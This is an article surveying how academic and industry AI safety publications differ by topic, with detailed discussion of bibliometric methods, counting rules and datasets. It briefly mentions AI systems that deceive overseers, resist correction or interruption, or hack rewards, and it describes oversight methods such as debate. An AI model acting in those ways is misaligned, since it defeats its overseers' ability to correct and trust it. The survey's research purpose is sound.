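# Safety research topics in academic and industry AI publications

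## The two sectors and the subjects they study

AI safety research aims to find or reduce harm from artificial intelligence systems. Universities and public institutes publish it, as do companies that build these systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The academic and industry sectors differ in how much they publish on each subject. Universities are commonly said to lean toward fairness, privacy and robustness, and companies toward interpretability, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and scalable oversight. This section examines how well that description has held since 2020.

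"Lean toward" refers to the share of a sector's safety papers that deal with a subject. If a company publishes 50 safety papers and 20 of them deal with interpretability, its topic share is 40%. A university with 100 interpretability papers out of 500 has a topic share of 20%, although it published five times as many interpretability papers. So the summary could be true even if universities wrote most of the papers on every subject in it.

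### Six subjects

Fairness researchers try to find and reduce unjustified differences in how a system treats groups of people. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) cites a well-known case in which a deployed health algorithm referred too few Black patients for care. The research problem is to measure the gap in referrals between equally ill patients, find its cause, and close it.

Privacy researchers try to stop models and training methods from revealing personal data. For example, a language model trained on web text may have memorized somebody's home address. Researchers study whether a user can write a prompt that makes the model repeat it, and whether developers can train the model so that nobody can recover information about any one person's record.

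Robustness is how well a system keeps working on unusual inputs or on inputs someone has designed to make it fail. For example, an image classifier trained on clean photographs may fail on blurred ones. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, explain that a researcher testing a system against hostile inputs has to specify a "threat model", meaning the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. In red-teaming, the tester plays a malicious user and tests the system as people will actually use it.

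Interpretability is the study of why a model produces its outputs. For example, a language model given the text "ABABA" will probably continue with "B". *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) uses this example to show what an explanation can look like. Certain attention heads (components that control which earlier parts of a text the model draws on) locate a previous "A" and work together with other heads that retrieve what came after it.

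RLHF trains a model toward outputs that people prefer. In the usual version, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the first model to give answers that the second scores highly. Developers can use it, for example, to make a language model follow instructions when writing thousands of ideal answers is impractical. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that RLHF is useful because people find it easier to judge an answer to a complex task than to produce a good one.

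That advantage disappears once people can no longer judge the answers either. Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise systems in that situation. In one proposal, called debate, a model defends its answer against challenges from another system, often a copy of itself, and the human supervisor decides which system won. Researchers can test such a method with a design called "sandwiching", in which they choose a task on which the model is better than the supervisor but worse than an expert. For example, a layperson might supervise a model on medical questions, and a doctor would then check how well the supervision worked.

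### Explainability and mechanistic interpretability

Companies can lead on one branch of interpretability and not on another. Explainability covers single decisions and is meant for users, often without examining the model's internal workings. For example, a bank might tell a rejected loan applicant that her income counted most against her. Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe the older work on explainable AI as fairly coarse, showing, for instance, which parts of an input had the largest effect on the output. Mechanistic interpretability reconstructs the computations inside the network, as in the "ABABA" case. The loan applicant has little use for a list of attention heads, but an engineer who worries that a model might deceive its overseers will not learn much from a highlighted input.

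Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the term "mechanistic" to Chris Olah, who first used it publicly in a series of posts that OpenAI researchers began in March 2020. He wanted to distinguish the work from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that matter most to an image classifier. Scepticism about those methods was growing at the time. Researchers from the project later moved to Anthropic, where they kept the term but turned from images to language.

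Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) had already been publishing analyses of linguistic structure in neural models since at least 2016, and had held a dedicated workshop since 2018. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), many NLP researchers later complained that the newcomers were rediscovering existing methods, and the newcomers answered that their detailed explanations gave deeper insight.

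Saphra and Wiegreffe find four meanings of "mechanistic interpretability" in use. The strictest technical meaning requires a causal account of how internal representations turn input into output, while a looser one covers any study of a model's internals. Some people use the term for any research from the community that formed around Olah's work and AI safety, and others use it for all interpretability research on language models. A count restricted to Olah's community will tend to favour companies, because the community began inside them. A count of all research on model internals includes years of work by NLP researchers. Searching for the term doesn't solve this problem, because academia has not broadly adopted it, according to *Unboxing the Black Box*.

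Even technical definitions of mechanistic interpretability differ. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) requires explanations to be causal and falsifiable, among other conditions, and explicitly separates the field from concept-based interpretability, which looks for human concepts in a model's internal states. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) classifies concept-based methods as mechanistic interpretability. It counts 69 papers on these methods and 66 on circuit analysis, the kind of work for which Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability".

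### Where safety research ends

The larger dispute is over which papers count as safety research. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, argue for a broad definition that includes ordinary reliability work. They searched two academic databases for AI terms combined with words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", then added papers by following citations from 11 influential works. They sorted the resulting 383 papers by the risk each addresses. The largest group deals with noise and outliers, such as classifiers that perform badly when some training labels are wrong. The smallest group includes papers on agents that modify themselves or resist correction.

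From this they conclude that AI safety continues the engineering tradition that keeps aircraft and nuclear plants reliable. They also think a narrow focus on existential risk is harmful because it may exclude researchers who care about safety for other reasons, mislead the public about the field, and lead people who doubt the predictions of catastrophe to resist safety measures in general.

The review is good evidence that much peer-reviewed work fits a broad definition of safety, but weaker evidence that this definition is the right one, because a search for "robust" will find robustness papers. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh did exclude papers without a clear safety motivation. They also acknowledge that the review covers no forum posts and few preprints, where safety research often first appears. The search closed on 1 November 2023.

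Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue on philosophical grounds for a broad definition, under which a project is safety research if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. They reject a definition limited to catastrophes from future systems, partly because it can split a single problem in two. A language model, for example, produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in its training text. They add that two teams could run similar experiments and only the team that mentioned future systems would get credit for safety work. They also reject a definition limited to engineering methods, which would exclude theoretical work on whether intelligent agents have reason to seek power.

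One worry is that a field open to every harm will neglect the worst ones. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that work on catastrophes would still come first if it had the most merit as harm reduction, but not automatically. This assumes that researchers and funders can compare merits across very different harms. Some people may want a protected field for catastrophic risk because they doubt that.

Silva and Oduro apply a narrow definition, and do so in order to criticise it. Safety here means aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk. They chose it because companies' own safety frameworks use it to decide which risks require action. Applied to 69,290 papers from ten conferences, the rules cut straight through four of the six subjects:

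| Subject | Counts as safety | Goes to another class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fairness | Social bias studied mainly as a safety problem of frontier models | Other work on social bias in language models (ethics) |
| Privacy | Attacks that extract data from large language models | Privacy-preserving training (ethics) |
| Robustness | Hostile inputs to language models and agents | Hostile inputs to narrow vision models (reliability) |
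| Interpretability | General insight into how models represent or reason | Explanations for affected people (ethics); after-the-fact explanation of narrow or deployed models (reliability) |

Many papers on the three subjects that the common summary assigns to universities are excluded here, before author affiliations are considered. Silva and Oduro showed how much a boundary can matter by comparing their classification with an earlier one by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, who used a broader definition. Of the 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled safety, only 27.3% stayed in Silva and Oduro's safety class. Another 31.0% went to reliability, 32.1% to general machine learning and 9.6% to ethics. The two classifications agreed far more on ethics papers, at 81.1%.

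Part of the confusion comes from a 2021 agenda for "ML safety" by researchers from UC Berkeley, Google and OpenAI, which listed robustness among its problems and stressed long-term and long-tail risks. Silva and Oduro treat the agenda as the source of Roytburg and Miller's broad definition, while Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite it as an example of the narrow, catastrophe-centred view. Both readings are fair because the agenda lists a broad range of subjects under a narrow stated purpose.

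A survey's search terms can also set a topic's boundaries without anyone arguing for them. *AI safety* (2020), a bibliometric survey, required the word "ethics" in its search for fairness papers and searched for adversarial robustness papers using only the phrase "adversarial examples". These searches exclude fairness papers that never mention ethics and papers that refer to hostile inputs only as attacks.

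### How much of the work universities do

Safety researchers have argued on web forums over how much academia contributes, and the argument turns on this boundary. Hardly anybody disputes that academic AI research is enormous next to the group of people who work specifically on the safety of advanced AI. The case for a large academic contribution starts from that size. Let *S* be the share of academic AI work that deals with the safety of present systems, *C* the share that tries to make systems more capable, *o* the part of that capability work that also helps safety, and *t* the fraction of all this that would carry over to much more advanced systems. Then

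relevant share = (*S* + *C* × *o*) × *t*

In an invented example where *S* is 6%, *C* is 80%, *o* is 5% and *t* is 10%, the relevant share is 1%. In a field of 50,000 academics, that is equivalent to 500 researchers, more than a dedicated group of 200.

Sceptics accept the arithmetic but object that it gives too much weight to research with other aims. They think aligning advanced systems needs focused attention, and that people working on something else will seldom come across its core difficulties. For example, universities produce a great deal of explainability research, but much of it aims to win users' trust and reveals little about how a model works. If an hour of such adjacent research is worth a fifth of an hour of dedicated research, the 500 academics count as 100, and if it is worth a fiftieth, they count as 10.

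Defenders of academia answer that universities have far more senior people who can train juniors, and that hard theoretical questions are sometimes solved by someone who was free to follow their curiosity. They also expect more academics to take up safety as it becomes more respectable. Nobody has measured the relative value of work in the two sectors, so the disagreement is mostly one of judgement.

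Some members of the dedicated group work at universities, so the group is not the same as industry, but the argument still applies to publication counts. Counting papers under a narrow definition of safety research in effect gives work outside that definition zero value, while counting under a broad definition gives it full value. Universities do most of the safety research under the broad definition and much less under the narrow one, though not necessarily less than companies.

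### Two hard cases

RLHF is hard to classify under any definition of safety research that depends on a paper's aim. It began as a safety method for giving a system goals that nobody could write down as a formula, and Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh list instruction-following through human feedback among the influential contributions on the control of AI systems. But the same training makes a chatbot follow instructions, which customers pay for, so a company has a reason to work on it whatever its views on safety. A method that halved the number of human comparisons RLHF requires would help anyone who wants a safer model and anyone who wants a more popular one, and the paper's abstract might mention either goal.

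Silva and Oduro used a language model to judge whether safety or ethics was a real goal of each paper or a side note, and dropped the papers where it was a side note. A second model made the same decision for 85% of papers. Agreement beyond chance was only 0.46, where 1 is perfect, which makes this the least reliable label in the study. However, this statistic runs low when most papers get the same answer, as they did here.

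Grouping topics also makes findings harder to interpret. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* counts 78 papers on RLHF-type fine-tuning separately from 29 on scalable oversight frameworks. Many datasets would put both under "alignment", and nearly three quarters of those 107 papers would be about RLHF-type fine-tuning. A finding that companies lean toward alignment might therefore be very weak evidence about scalable oversight.

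The other hard case is an author who works in both sectors. A doctoral student might start an interpretability paper during a summer at an AI company, using its models and computers, and finish it at her university, perhaps working on her supervisor's idea. Whether the paper counts as academic or industry depends on which affiliation she lists, and she may list both. If a company researcher is also a coauthor, the paper is mixed, and some datasets credit it to both sectors while others divide the credit between them. In Saphra and Wiegreffe's paper, for example, Wiegreffe lists both the University of Washington and Ai2, a nonprofit institute that is neither a university nor a company.

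## How papers are sorted by subject and sector

Researchers compare the two sectors by collecting a set of papers, labeling each by subject and by its authors' sector, and counting the papers in each category. Their choices at each step can change the result considerably.

Gaps in publication databases make papers harder to collect. For *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, Yamauchi and Katsurai (2024) wanted every paper from two large AI conferences, AAAI and IJCAI, between 2010 and 2023. The usual databases omitted many of these papers or recorded them inaccurately, so the researchers downloaded 20,549 PDFs from the conference websites and extracted the affiliations themselves.

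Researchers assign the subject label by searching for keywords, training a classifier on papers that people have labelled, or asking a language model to read each abstract. They base the sector label on the affiliations printed in the paper, which authors write in many ways. Someone at Berkeley might put the department first, abbreviate its name, or add a postal address. Yamauchi and Katsurai used software to match these strings to the Research Organization Registry (ROR), a public list that gives each organisation a type, such as "Education" or "Company". Where no match was good enough, they used votes from three automatic methods to decide whether the institution was academic or industrial. Four people then settled the 1,842 split votes by hand, which took about 35 hours.

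Researchers using the registry must still decide how to classify organisations that are neither universities nor companies. Yamauchi and Katsurai count only the type "Company" as industry, so their academic group includes nonprofits, hospitals and government bodies. A paper by a nonprofit institute such as Ai2 would count as academic in their dataset.

### Topic share and specialisation ratio

The specialisation ratio compares a sector's topic share with the same topic's share in the whole dataset:

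specialisation ratio = sector's topic share ÷ topic's share of all safety papers

A ratio above 1 means that the sector leans toward the topic. In the following invented example, no paper has authors from both sectors.

| | Safety papers | Interpretability papers | Topic share | Specialisation ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Universities | 9,000 | 900 | 10% | 0.9 |
| Companies | 500 | 150 | 30% | 2.7 |
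| Both | 9,500 | 1,050 | 11% | 1 |

Universities have six times as many interpretability papers, yet companies are the ones that lean toward the subject.

The universities' ratio of 0.9 looks almost neutral, although their topic share is only a third of the companies' share. Universities wrote 95% of the papers, so they largely determine the average. Even if they had written every interpretability paper, their ratio would be only 1.06, while the companies' ratio could in principle reach 19. The ratios are therefore best read alongside the topic shares.

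The ratio also depends on which papers count as safety research. If a narrower definition excluded 4,500 university papers on fairness, privacy or the robustness of image classifiers, the universities' topic share for interpretability would double to 20%. The companies' ratio would fall from 2.7 to 1.4, even though the number of interpretability papers had not changed.

Labelling mistakes can hide a difference between sectors too. If a classifier wrongly marks 5% of each sector's other papers as interpretability, the companies' ratio in the original example falls to 2.2, because a few extra percentage points increase a 10% share proportionally more than a 30% share. Mistakes can also create a difference if they mostly affect one sector's papers, for instance if a classifier recognises a phrase that companies use but misses the academic name for the same method.

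### Counting a mixed paper

The example above avoided papers with authors from both sectors. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, illustrate their method with a real one, a paper on socially responsible algorithms by Lu Cheng, Kush Varshney and Huan Liu. Cheng and Liu gave Arizona State University as their affiliation, and Varshney gave IBM. The credit for this paper depends on the counting rule:

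| Rule | Academic credit | Industry credit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full counting: every sector involved gets a whole paper | 1 | 1 |
| Fractional counting: each institution gets its fraction of the authors | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| First-author counting: the first author's sector gets the paper | 1 | 0 |
| Separate class: neither sector gets it | 0 | 0 |

Full counting measures how many papers each sector took part in, but the sectors' totals add up to more than the number of papers. Fractional counting avoids this but assumes that all authors contributed equally. First-author counting suits a field where the first author usually writes the paper, though it gives no credit to a supervisor or to the company that supplied the computers. Putting mixed papers in a separate class avoids dividing the credit, but it removes them from any comparison of two sectors.

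### The Research Almanac

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO)'s *Research Almanac* is a public dashboard that shows which countries, organisations and companies publish most on a topic, including AI safety. ETO is a project of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University.

The figures come from the Merged Academic Corpus, a private database of over 280 million scholarly articles, preprints and working papers in all fields. According to ETO's *Documentation* for the corpus, ETO builds it by merging The Lens, OpenAlex, Semantic Scholar, Papers with Code and the preprint server arXiv. About a fifth of the articles have no recorded author and about half have no abstract. These shares are for all fields, so they may be higher or lower for AI papers. ETO warns that companies may never write up or publish some of their research.

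ETO finds safety papers in two stages. It first picks out AI research using models trained on the subject tags that arXiv's authors and editors assign. It then uses another classifier to identify which of those papers deal with safety.

For the second classifier, ETO defined AI safety research as research focused on making AI systems do what they are meant to do in the real world with minimal harmful side effects. The definition covers robustness, explainability, undesired bias, alignment with human intentions, and the monitoring and control of AI systems. It excludes most privacy-preserving machine learning and purely theoretical arguments about what fairness is. ETO calls the definition intentionally broad and warns that the figures may not match a more specific idea of safety. Despite its breadth, the definition leaves out much of one of the three subjects that people usually associate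 with universities.

ETO staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and labelled each as relevant to AI safety or not. Other CSET researchers independently labelled 256 of them and agreed with the first label 75% of the time. The developers then wrote 83 simple rules, most of them based on keywords, and used these to give rough labels to another 15,000 AI articles. Finally, they trained a statistical model on the rough labels.

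ETO reports that the model had a precision of 73.1% and a recall of 79.8% against the hand labels. This means that about 73 of every 100 articles it marks as safety research are correct, and that it finds about 80 of every 100 safety research articles. The two kinds of error partly cancel, so the total is fairly close. If the model marks 1,000 articles, about 731 are correct and it has missed about 185 others, so the true number is roughly 916. The mix of subjects could be further off, because a keyword rule will find a paper with "adversarial robustness" in its title more easily than one that describes the same problem in new terms.

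Some of the rules also used the publication year. This may help separate safety papers from others, but it could distort measurements of growth based on the dataset, because the model may have learned to label papers from some years as safety research more often.

#### What the 2019 to 2024 figures contain

The figures on the Almanac's *AI safety* page cover 2019 to 2024, and ETO last updated the site on 11 August 2026. American organisations appear on 11,829 articles, or 21% of the total, and Chinese organisations on 6,772, or 12%. Dividing either count by its percentage gives a total of about 56,000 articles.

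Eight of the top ten institutions by number of articles are universities or public institutes. Carnegie Mellon University leads with 646 articles, followed by Tsinghua University with 588 and the Chinese Academy of Sciences with 494. The two companies are Google, in seventh place with 363, and Microsoft, in tenth with 326.

Google's name is missing from the text of the table, so it has to be inferred. The company table on ETO's page about autonomous systems has the same gap at the top. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* lists companies from that table, and Google is the only one listed there that the table does not name.

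The autonomy table also lists "DeepMind (Google)" separately, with 29 articles. This fits ETO's warning that it does not merge parts of an organisation with their parent, so Google's 363 safety articles probably leave out DeepMind's. DeepMind is not among the ten leading companies in AI safety, where Baidu is tenth with 76 articles. If ETO counts DeepMind separately there too, DeepMind has at most 76 safety articles, and adding them would bring Google's total to 439 at most.

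The ten leading companies' counts sum to 1,787, about 3% of the 56,000 articles. ETO uses full counting, and its *Documentation* for the Almanac gives the example of a paper by authors from the universities of Texas and Tokyo, which counts once for each university. An article by Google and Microsoft authors likewise appears twice in the 1,787, so the ten companies' recorded share is at most about 3%. The share for all companies must be higher, because the table omits smaller companies and some articles list no affiliation.

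Companies account for a larger share of highly cited safety articles, which ETO defines as the most cited tenth from each year, than of safety articles overall. Google appears on about 0.6% of all safety articles but on 119, or about 2%, of the highly cited ones. A third of Google's safety articles reached the top tenth, compared with 26% of Microsoft's, 25% of Tsinghua's and 20% of Carnegie Mellon's. A count of articles therefore understates how much other researchers draw on company work. But citations also reflect a company's fame and the popularity of its systems, and under full counting Google gets full credit for papers it wrote with universities.

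The Almanac does not split safety subjects by sector. ETO ranks organisations by their total number of safety articles, so readers cannot work out from the page what fraction of Google's 363 articles deal with interpretability, or whether that fraction is higher than Carnegie Mellon's. ETO has added pages on adversarial machine learning and on AI and information privacy, but it treats these as separate topics, not as subdivisions of the safety total.

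Researchers could build such a comparison from a public file that marks each work in OpenAlex as safety research or not. ETO's *Documentation* for the file shows a single yes-or-no field for AI safety, produced by the same classifier, so researchers would have to label the subjects themselves. They would also need another way to find companies missing from OpenAlex's institutions, such as Anthropic.

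#### Why the editions do not show a trend

The Almanac has appeared in several editions. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* covers 2017 to 2022, and ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* covers 2018 to 2023.

| Years | Safety articles | American share | American articles | Leading producers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | 40% | about 12,000 | Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford among them |
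| 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | 30% | about 13,500 | Google, Carnegie Mellon, Stanford |
| 2019–2024 | about 56,000 | 21% | 11,829 | Carnegie Mellon, Tsinghua, Chinese Academy of Sciences |

The table is poor evidence of a trend, even though it shows the American share halving and Google dropping from the top three to seventh place. The last two editions cover five of the same six years, with 2024 replacing 2018 in the later one. For the American total to fall by about 1,700, American organisations would have had to publish about 1,700 more safety articles in 2018 than in 2024. That is very hard to believe, because their output grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024, and safety research worldwide grew by 312% between 2018 and 2023.

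A change of method is a much better explanation. CSET's *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* describes an earlier version of the corpus that drew on six databases, including Web of Science, which is not among the present five. In October 2025 ETO also updated its data sources and the model that matches affiliations to organisations. These changes could alter both the set of articles and the number credited to each country or company. It is unclear which change had the most effect. China's share stayed at 12% throughout, so the effect was not the same everywhere.

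Growth rates within one edition are more reliable, since ETO calculates them with the same method. Rates for recent years can still be off because new articles take time to reach the corpus. ETO's rule of thumb is that data for the latest two years may be materially incomplete.

### Sectors on arXiv

Many AI papers appear first on arXiv, where researchers post work before peer review or without it. Authors choose from categories such as artificial intelligence (cs.AI), machine learning (cs.LG), and computation and language (cs.CL), but there is no category for safety. A paper on extracting personal data from a language model might go under language, machine learning or security, and Cheng, Varshney and Liu put their paper on responsible algorithms mainly under computers and society. Counting safety papers on arXiv therefore requires a keyword search or a classifier, and with either method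 it can be hard to decide which borderline papers to include.

Researchers can use the categories to study the sectors in AI research as a whole. Maganur and Kejriwal collected about 127,000 papers that carried the cs.AI label between 2021 and 2025. They looked up the authors' affiliations in OpenAlex or, when a paper was not there, in the web version of the paper. They then had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, use the authors' names and affiliations to label each paper as academic, industry, mixed or unknown.

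The model correctly assigned 87% of a hand-checked sample of 100 papers. Many of its errors came from missing or badly formatted affiliations, so Maganur and Kejriwal added a second pass for papers in which it had found no clear institution. In this pass, they also gave the model the authors' email domains. For instance, an address ending in bu.edu identified Boston University in a paper whose affiliations had run together. Accuracy rose to 93%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 94%, but the difference was too small to justify the much higher cost of running it on every paper.

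The rules for email domains count .gov and .mil addresses as academia and commercial domains such as .com and .ai as industry, and they leave some .org addresses as unknown. A nonprofit might therefore end up in any of the three groups depending on its domain, and a student who gives a private .com address could be mistaken for a company employee. A sample of 100 papers is too small to show how often this happens.

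Even after the second pass, the affiliations of 32% of the papers from 2021 and 37% of those from 2025 remained unknown. To find out what these papers were, Maganur and Kejriwal inspected 50 from each year by hand. Most were academic, but the mixed proportion was 30% in 2025, up from 18% to 20% in 2021 and 2022. They then assigned the remaining unknown papers at random in the proportions they had found for that year. This changes the picture of mixed papers:

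| | 2021 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Among classified papers** | | |
| Academic only | 61.7% | 64.6% |
| Industry only | 8.6% | 9.1% |
| Mixed | 29.7% | 26.2% |
| **After reassigning unknown papers** | | |
| Academic only | 64.3% | 63.7% |
| Industry only | 9.0% | 8.7% |
| Mixed | 26.6% | 27.6% |

Among the classified papers, collaboration between the sectors seems to decline. After the reassignment, the decline disappears and the small rise in the industry-only share becomes a small fall. The reassigned figures are imprecise because the sample has only 50 papers. The true mixed proportion among the unknown papers of 2025 could easily be anywhere from 17% to 43%, which would put the overall mixed share between about 23% and 32%. The data for December 2025 are also incomplete. The sector mix on arXiv probably changed little in these five years, although the number of papers more than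 tripled.

Maganur and Kejriwal also asked whether the sectors work together as often as chance would predict. If authors formed teams at random, a team of *k* people would include both sectors with probability

1 − *a*ᵏ − *c*ᵏ

where *a* is the academic fraction of all authors and *c* the company fraction. Their counts imply values of roughly 0.72 and 0.28 if half of the authors on each mixed paper belong to each sector. A team of five would then be mixed about 80% of the time. The real share of mixed papers was usually between 15% and 25% of all papers in a month, and dividing the real share by the expected one gave values between 0.23 and 0.37. Reassigning the unknown papers raised this range to between 0.33 and 0.47.

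Maganur and Kejriwal suggest that the cost of computing may be keeping the sectors apart. That may be true, but random mixing is a very demanding standard. People mostly write papers with colleagues from the same building, so authors from any two large universities would probably score well below 1 too. The measure also showed no sustained trend over the five years, while the cost of training leading models rose. Maganur and Kejriwal leave open whether the sectors' research topics are diverging and propose studying this in future work.

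About 35% of the classified arXiv papers of 2025 have a company author, compared with about 11% of papers at AAAI and IJCAI over 14 years. The ten leading companies account for at most 3% of the Almanac's safety articles. To find out whether companies neglect safety, researchers would have to compare safety papers with other AI papers from the same collection. Of these figures, only the Almanac's is specifically about safety, and it covers only ten companies while including journals from around the world.

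### Who leads mixed papers

For mixed papers, the first author's affiliation gives some idea of which sector did most of the writing. Yamauchi and Katsurai found 1,919 mixed papers at AAAI and IJCAI. Academic and industry researchers each led half of those published in 2010. The academic share peaked in 2012 and then stayed at about 80%.

This supports the view that academics write most of the papers that the two sectors produce together. It is weaker evidence about who had the idea or paid for the work, because a doctoral student on a company internship may list only her university. The pattern also may not hold for American safety research, because eight of the ten academic institutions with the most mixed papers are Chinese, and Microsoft Research Asia and Alibaba lead among the companies.

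If a fifth of the mixed cs.AI papers of 2025, those with both company and other authors, had a first author from a company, the choice of counting rule would have a large effect on the industry share. Only 9% of the classified papers were written entirely by companies. First-author counting would bring the industry share to 14%. Fractional counting would give about 22%, assuming that half of the authors on a typical mixed paper work for companies. Full counting gives 35%.

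The rule can also affect which subjects companies seem to favour. In the same data, about 74% of papers with a company author also have an academic author, while 29% of papers with an academic author also have a company author. Under full counting, then, most of the papers counted as company research are mixed. In an invented example where 40% of company-only safety papers and 15% of mixed ones deal with interpretability, the topic's share of company safety papers would be 40% without the mixed papers and about 22% with them.

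How much this matters depends on whether mixed papers resemble academic ones. Yamauchi and Katsurai trained a language model to tell from an abstract whether a paper was mixed or had no company author. It was right 61% of the time on a balanced set, where guessing would give about 50%, and they concluded that the content may not differ much. But the classifier could also have done poorly because it had too few examples or because abstracts leave out what distinguishes the papers. The test also covered all of AI, so mixed safety papers could still differ in subject from purely academic ones.

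## Subjects studied before chatbots, 2010 to 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Judging whether academia and industry have since moved apart or closer together requires knowing what each published before then. No study measured this for all six subjects at once. Two bibliometric studies estimated the size of safety subjects without separating the sectors. Two others separated the sectors but looked at AI research as a whole or at its ethical and social side.

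### Large and small subjects

The 2020 survey *AI safety* covers papers from 1985 to 2019 in eleven areas. Six are broad: AI ethics, AI policy, fairness, privacy, adversarial robustness, and interpretability together with explainability. The other five are narrower technical problems:

- value alignment, or giving a system goals that match human values
- reward hacking, where a system scores well in a way its designers did not intend
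- interruptibility, or making sure people can stop a system
- safe exploration, or learning by trial and error without catastrophic mistakes
- distributional shift, where a system meets data unlike its training data

The researchers adjusted their search terms on Scopus, a large database of academic publications, until about 90% of the results they sampled were relevant. They then ran the same searches on Web of Science and Google Scholar.

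Interpretability contributed most to the field's growth. Adversarial robustness and AI ethics also grew strongly, while AI policy had hardly any papers before 2018. Value alignment grew quickly from a very small base, and few people worked on reward hacking or interruptibility. Fairness and privacy grew only slightly, which is surprising because people now associate both subjects with universities. The slight growth in fairness may be due to the search, which missed papers that never used the word "ethics".

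Many of these interpretability researchers seem to have been building models that people could read directly, or turning neural networks into lists of rules. Most of this research was probably quite unlike the work on attention heads that companies later became known for. "Deep learning" is a keyword on 1,910 of the survey's papers, but "decision trees" is a keyword on 1,017 and "fuzzy systems", which reason with degrees of truth, on 929. The journal with the most technical safety papers was *Expert Systems with Applications*.

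Some research on long-term problems does not appear in the databases. The survey's example is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that decided not to publish most of its work for security reasons.

Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, looked for research on robustness, interpretability and reward learning. They used a map of science from CSET that groups papers into clusters according to which papers cite each other, rather than relying on search terms alone. A cluster can therefore include a relevant paper that uses none of the expected words. In reward learning, of which RLHF is one form, a system uses people's behaviour or feedback to work out what they want, so nobody has to write the goal as a formula.

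They began with the 42 clusters in which at least half of the papers were about AI and at least 5% contained one of their keywords. They read 20 to 30 titles from each and kept the 13 clusters that seemed to be about safety. They then read a random sample of titles and abstracts from each of the 13 and discarded any cluster in which fewer than 40% of the papers were relevant. This left eight clusters with a total of 15,197 papers.

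| Subject | Clusters | Papers | Estimated share relevant | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robustness | 3 | 6,154 | 92% | Almost no papers before 2014, very rapid growth from about 2017 |
| Interpretability | 2 | 5,004 | 84% | Rapid growth in the second half of the 2010s |
| Reward learning | 3 | 4,039 | 63% to 72% | Steadier, with more papers in the early 2010s |

The relevance figures here are averages weighted by cluster size. Reward learning has a range because Toner and Acharya give two estimates for each of two of its clusters, such as 81% and 56% for one of them.

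Robustness research in these clusters was mostly about adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. One cluster almost entirely on this topic contains 4,406 of the 6,154 papers. Toner and Acharya wonder whether the topic's prestige led researchers to neglect related problems. It may have, but their search method also skewed the results toward adversarial examples. They left "distributional shift" out of their keywords because people use the phrase in so many areas of machine learning, and this made research on accidental failures harder to find.

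Interpretability was harder to define. About 30% of the papers come from a cluster on extracting decision rules from neural networks, which fits the keywords in the 2020 survey. Toner and Acharya excluded a cluster of 548 papers on natural language processing because they judged only 16% of it relevant, though they call that estimate especially tentative. The excluded cluster included work on how networks represent language, so their count omits some of the research that led to the later study of language models.

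The reward-learning clusters are mainly about robots. The largest deals with robots that learn by watching people perform a task, and Toner and Acharya hesitated to include it. They suspected that much of the research aimed to make robots more responsive to their users and had little to do with safety. They also searched for "human feedback" and "scalable supervision", but found no cluster devoted to scalable oversight. Some papers on it may have been in larger clusters on reinforcement learning. Even so, the subject was too small before 2021 for anyone to say much about which sector led it.

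Toner and Acharya estimate that the eight clusters together made up less than 1% of AI research. They give figures by country and region but not for companies. The United States led on all three subjects. China was growing fast in robustness but was much further behind in interpretability, where the European Union was a close second. Toner and Acharya suggest that the EU's 2016 data protection law may have encouraged European work on explanations, because it seemed to give people a right to have automated decisions explained.

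### What companies specialised in

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2022, first posted in 2020) compared the sectors directly in *A narrowing of AI research?* They downloaded the 1.84 million articles on arXiv up to August 2020. To find AI papers, they took everything in four arXiv categories and added papers from other categories that used the same technical vocabulary unusually often. They got the authors' affiliations from Microsoft Academic Graph, a database of publications, and the type of each institution from a public register. DeepMind's papers appeared under Google and OpenAI was missing from the register, so they collected both companies' papers from the companies' websites.

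Klinger and colleagues then used a topic model, a statistical method that finds sets of words that tend to occur together. Each set, such as one containing "clinical", "patients" and "healthcare", is a topic, and each abstract is a mixture of topics. The model found 750 topics, and they removed 193 that were too general or too hard to interpret. They compared each remaining topic's share among papers with a company author to its share among papers without one. Unlike the specialisation ratio, this comparison does not depend on how many papers are in each group.

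Some of their examples bear on safety:

| Typical words in the topic | Group with the higher share |
| --- | --- |
| adversarial examples, adversarial training, adversarial attacks | Companies |
| recommendation, recommender systems | Companies |
| advertising, clicks, revenue | Companies |
| GPU, CPU, TensorFlow, optimizations | Companies |
| security, internet of things, vulnerabilities | Academia |
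| law, society, legal, ethical | Academia |
| clinical, patients, healthcare | Academia |
| autonomous driving, vehicles, road | Academia |

The split on law and ethics fits the common summary, but the split on adversarial examples does not. Adversarial examples were the largest topic in robustness research at the time, and companies leaned toward them. Universities leaned toward a security topic, but judging by its typical words, it seems to be more about protecting connected devices and software than about studying how models fail. Klinger and colleagues also found a privacy topic but do not name a leading sector for it.

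These results show the direction of each difference but give little information about its size. Sixty percent of the papers with a company author also had an author from an educational institution. If those mixed papers resemble academic ones, the gaps understate how much companies working alone differ from universities.

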